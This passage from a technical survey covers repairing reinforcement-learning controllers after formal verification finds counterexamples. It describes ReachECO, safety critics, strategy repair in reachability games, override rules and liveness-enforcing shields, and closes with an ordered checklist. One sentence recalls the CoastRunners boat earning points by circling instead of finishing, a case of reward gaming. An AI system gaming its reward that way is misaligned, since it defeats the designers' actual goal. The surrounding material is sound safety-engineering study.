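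## Repairing a controller from its counterexamples

Once an engineer has confirmed a counterexample, its kind determines where to start repairing the controller. A bad prefix ends in a violation, so the engineer can work backwards to the last step at which another action would have prevented it. A loop that never reaches the goal has no such last step. Several of its steps may offer a way out, and some of these may only lead into another loop.

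### Working back from a collision

In the earlier example, the cart with momentum can coast or slow down by 1 at each step. It coasted from position 13 to 8 at speed 5, then braked to 4 and then 1 before hitting the wall. Blocking the last action wouldn't have helped, because at position 1 and speed 3 both actions lead to a collision.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* presents ReachECO, a procedure that finds the step to change. It needs a cell-based controller, with one action for each cell, and works as follows:

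1. Push boxes of states forward from the permitted starts. A box fails if its next move may touch an unsafe state or lead to a state from which ReachECO already knows that no action can prevent a violation.
2. For each failing box, look for another action that is safe for one step.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for actions that are safe for two steps, then three, and so on.
4. Store all the safe continuations found as a constraint on the controller.
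5. Have a solver choose one action per cell that satisfies every constraint so far, staying close to the original controller. If constraints conflict, go back further.
6. Repeat the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

For the cart, with a separate cell for each combination of position and speed, the backward search goes like this:

| Position and speed | Safe steps required | Result |
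|---|---|---|
| 1, speed 3 | 1 | Both actions hit the wall |
| 4, speed 4 | 2 | Coasting hits the wall, and braking leads to 1 at speed 3 |
| 8, speed 5 | 3 | Braking leads to 4 at speed 4, and coasting to 3 at speed 5, where both actions hit the wall |
| 13, speed 5 | 4 | Braking four times takes the cart safely through 9, 6 and 4 to 3 |

The number of required steps grows so that the search always covers the moment of the original collision. The search stops there, so a repair may only postpone the crash. For example, the cart could brake at 13 and 9, coast from 6 to 3, and brake again to reach 1 at speed 2. It is still safe at the step where the original cart crashed, but it will hit the wall on the next one. The repeated forward analysis finds this later collision and adds another constraint.

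The paper applies ReachECO to networks that convert exactly into digital circuits. The repair is a small extra circuit that detects the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. The correction is zero in every other cell, so the controller's output there is unchanged.

If ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the permitted starts breaks the safety requirement within the steps analysed. If later steps add no new states to the reachable set, this holds for any number of steps. The procedure is guaranteed to end if the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists, because there are finitely many cells, actions and steps. But it may end with "unknown", which doesn't prove that no safe controller exists, because the boxes overestimate the reachable states and the search usually tries only some of the actions.

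### What ReachECO repaired

| Task | Controllers certified | Time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 5 | 19 seconds on average | about 13% of the policy |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3 | 15, 23 and 65 minutes | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 42 seconds | 39 cells |

The cruise-control proofs cover runs of any length that start in about 96% of the region where a collision is avoidable. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. When the researchers supplied the exact boundary of that region in advance, ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed 8% of the policy. With the same information, retraining the same kind of controller took 25 seconds and changed 97%. Retraining conventional networks took 29 minutes and changed 48%. Without the boundary, a third retraining method, STLGym, produced no controller that was safe in every simulated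 run.

Before repair, one controller in the docking task violated the speed limit in 24% of simulated runs from the permitted starts. The repair changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The analysis continued for more than 850 steps, until every set had reached the goal, so in this case it also shows that the spacecraft docks. The permitted starts include all those in the competition problem that no tool has solved. That problem remains open because it involves a conventional network, while ReachECO certified controllers designed for easier verification.

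The car had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the forward analysis found a possible collision at the third step. The repair may have removed a rare failure, or it may only have compensated for the overestimated boxes. An auditor therefore shouldn't count repaired cells as confirmed faults in the original controller.

Long backward searches are the main limit. With the full range of cruise-control starts, ReachECO had to search at least 11 steps ahead. Eleven possible actions give 285 billion sequences of that length, so the researchers allowed only full braking as a replacement. On a smaller range of starts, remembering hopeless states cut the average time from 163 to 29 seconds. All three tasks have few state variables, and the method doesn't apply to an ordinary network without cells.

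### Retraining on counterexamples

Retraining works with any network, but it doesn't control which actions change. Controller B moves the cart by −0.6 while x is above 0.5. Suppose retraining shortens this move to −0.55. The cart now docks safely from 1.15 and 1.75, the two known counterexamples. But from 1.08, where B docked safely, it now goes to 0.53 and then hits the wall.

Suppose the learner responds to each new counterexample by halving the excess over 0.5, so that the next moves are −0.525 and −0.5125. Each round fixes all the earlier counterexamples but leaves a smaller range of failing starts just above 1, so the repair never finishes, even though a move of −0.5 would have been safe from every start.

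In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, Boetius and Leue (2024) use a verifier to find starting states that lead to violations, then change the policy to remove those violations while keeping the reward high. Training the policy with gradients through whole runs is difficult because the policy acts many times in each run, and the gradients can explode. The method therefore trains a second network, the *safety critic*, to estimate the smallest safety margin on the run from each state. A negative estimate means that the critic predicts a violation. Each round first corrects the critic on the known counterexamples and then changes the policy until the critic's estimates for them are no longer negative.

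After the policy changes, a critic trained only on the new policy's failures may no longer detect the old ones, so the policy can return to its original weights and start the cycle again. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data. If the procedure ends and the verifier misses no violations, the policy is safe, but the procedure is not guaranteed to end. The paper contains no experiments.

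*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) aims instead to reduce violations while an agent is still exploring an unknown environment. The method builds a small probabilistic model from the agent's experience. When violations become too frequent, a model checker extracts risky fragments of the model, much like the critical subsystems described earlier. The agent trains offline on simulations of these fragments, with a penalty for reaching an unsafe state, before it explores again.

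In four simulated navigation tasks, this raised the share of safe runs during training. The share rose most on a simple grid, from 29.9% to 57.2%, and least for a simulated Mars rover, from 68.1% to 77.5%. The paper reports that violations fell by an average of 40.3% compared with the standard algorithms Q-learning and DQN. But its results show that 40.3% is the average relative increase in the share of safe runs, and that violations fell by about 29%. The rover's reward fell from 0.947 to 0.86.

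| Method | Does it always end? | Can it cause new safety failures? |
|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes, but perhaps with "unknown" | Not from the permitted starts, if it returns a controller |
| Safety critics | No | Yes, but none remain if it ends and the verifier is complete |
| Offline training on fragments | It converges eventually, at no known time | Yes |

Trainify, which alternates retraining with model checking, also has to check the whole policy again after each round.

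### Breaking a loop

The robot in the earlier example circles between the corridor and the office and never reaches its charger. Suppose the corridor also leads to a kitchen, from which the robot always returns to the corridor through the hall. Sending the robot from the corridor to the kitchen breaks the original loop but creates a longer one. Sending it from the office to the charger instead solves the problem.

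The second change works because it leads to a state from which the goal is already certain. *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games* (Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli, 2024) bases a repair method on this observation. The method starts with the states from which the current strategy reaches the goal, then changes the strategy's choice at some other state so that it leads into that group. Each change enlarges the group, so it can't create a new loop. Repeating this until the group contains every state from which success is possible gives a correct strategy in polynomial time.

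The repair may change more actions than necessary. Finding the fewest changes is NP-complete, because one change can break several loops at once. *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games via a Graph Quotientation* (Calamoneri, Gaillard and colleagues) shrinks the problem by merging states that a single change would repair.

These methods are for finite graphs. The older *Program Repair as a Game*, by Jobstmann, Griesmayer and Bloem, also works on finite graphs and repairs finite-state programs that violate temporal-logic formulas. Nobody seems to have applied any of these methods to a neural policy. Cell-based controllers would be the natural candidates, but a verifier would first have to rule out spurious loops between cells.

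Another option is to retrain with a different reward. The potential-based rewards described earlier can use a ranking function V, such as the number of rooms between the robot and its charger, and reward each move by the amount it lowers V. V has to come from a map or another controller, because the faulty policy has no ranking function of its own.

These added rewards can't fix an original reward that favors circling. The boat in CoastRunners earned points on every lap, and added rewards that sum to zero over a lap would leave its total unchanged. The designer would have to change the original reward too. The closest test of the idea is the redesigned spacecraft controller described earlier, but its designers changed more than the reward, so the effect of changing the reward alone is unknown.

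### Rules and shields that force progress

An *override rule* leaves the network unchanged and replaces its action in specified situations. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) gives such a rule for Custard, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data. If Custard's inputs and output have stayed the same for ten rounds, the rule blocks that output once, so Custard must use its next choice. This prevents Custard from keeping the same rate forever without testing whether a higher one would work.

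Such a rule guarantees a different action, which may not lead to the goal. A robot that alternates between left and right turns never takes the same action twice in a row, so a rule against repetition wouldn't affect it. Rules can also combine to forbid every action. In Katz's example, a network has two possible outputs. One rule forbids the first output for certain inputs, and another forbids the second after it has occurred three times in a row. If one of those inputs keeps arriving, the network soon has no permitted output. Katz therefore recommends checking for deadlock after adding each rule. The paper demonstrates the rules on two systems but doesn't measure how well they work.

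A *shield* is a program that checks every action before the machine carries it out and replaces those that would break the requirement. Most shields enforce only safety. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that also blocks any action that would make the goal unachievable. The policy can still fail to pursue the goal. For example, this shield would never stop a robot from circling between the corridor and the office, because the robot could reach its charger at any time.

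Their shield also adapts when its assumptions about the environment prove false. In one test, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, and the original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the method weakens that assumption, and it weakens the pump's requirements only if no controller could otherwise satisfy them. An auditor should check which requirements remain after a repair. In the paper's two case studies, agents with the adaptive shield complied fully with the specification and earned near-optimal rewards.

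Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce liveness itself. Their shield counts how often the policy passes up an action that would lead to progress, and each time makes that action more likely. Suppose the robot always goes from the office back to the corridor, and the shield adds 0.1 to the weight of the charger after each visit. After n visits the probability of going to the charger is

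0.1n / (1 + 0.1n)

which reaches one half after ten visits. The shield also removes any action whose probability has fallen to a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, it removes the corridor after 190 visits, so the robot has to go to the charger. A smaller increase interferes less with the policy but allows more waiting.

For this guarantee, the shield needs a finite map of which states can follow which, but not the probabilities of those transitions. The experiments use a robot on a grid. According to Anand and colleagues, the problem of enforcing liveness on already trained policies is largely unaddressed.

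The evidence for repairing loops is therefore much thinner than for repairing collisions. ReachECO certified nine learned controllers with real-valued states. The work on loops consists of theorems about finite graphs, demonstrations of rules, and experiments on a grid. None of it takes a frozen neural policy with real-valued states, removes a confirmed loop, and proves that the policy always reaches its goal. If many trained policies are available, choosing another may be easier than repairing the current one, though only 2 of the 780 navigation policies described earlier passed all their checks.

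### When a safety repair prevents docking

Controller B hits the wall only when it moves from a position between 0.5 and 0.6. A simple shield could stop the cart whenever it is at 0.6 or below. From 1.15, the cart would then move to 0.55 and stay there, avoiding the wall but never reaching the dock, which begins at 0.5. The shield turns all of B's collisions, which came from a fifth of the starting positions, into liveness failures.

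ReachECO could make the same change if stopping were the only alternative action. Its proof only requires that runs that never reach the goal avoid the unsafe states, so the stopped cart would pass. A shield that keeps the goal achievable would expose the problem if the cart could only stop or move by −0.6, because no sequence of those actions docks it from 1.15. If the cart could also move by −0.3, the goal would remain achievable from 0.55, and the shield would let the cart wait there forever.

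Adding a rule against waiting doesn't help when the only moves are 0 and −0.6. At 0.55 the safety shield forbids −0.6, and after a while the new rule forbids 0, which leaves the controller with no permitted move.

An order of checks that catches these failures follows from the earlier sections, though it isn't an established standard:

1. Freeze the repaired controller together with its shield, rules and counters, and treat them all as part of the state and the policy.
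2. Replay every saved counterexample, including those from earlier repairs.
3. Check that the controller always has a permitted action.
4. Prove safety again for all permitted starts and disturbances.
5. Search for runs that never reach the goal, starting in the states where the repair changed the action. Then check whether the controller can reach those states from a permitted start.
6. Prove that the controller reaches the goal, and check any deadlines again, since a safer controller may be slower.
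7. If any check fails, change the controller and start again from the first step.

Safety comes before liveness because a ranking function needs an invariant, which the safety proof can supply. Searching from the changed states saves work because any new violation must pass through at least one of them; otherwise the old controller would have produced the same run. ReachECO lists the cells it changes, but retraining may change almost every action, in which case the search has to cover the whole policy.

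The stopped cart passes the first four checks. It fails the fifth because it never moves from positions between 0.5 and 0.6, which it can reach from a start such as 1.15. A better repair moves the cart by −0.3 from those positions. The cart then docks from every permitted start within three steps, and V(x) = x falls by at least 0.3 at each step on the way.
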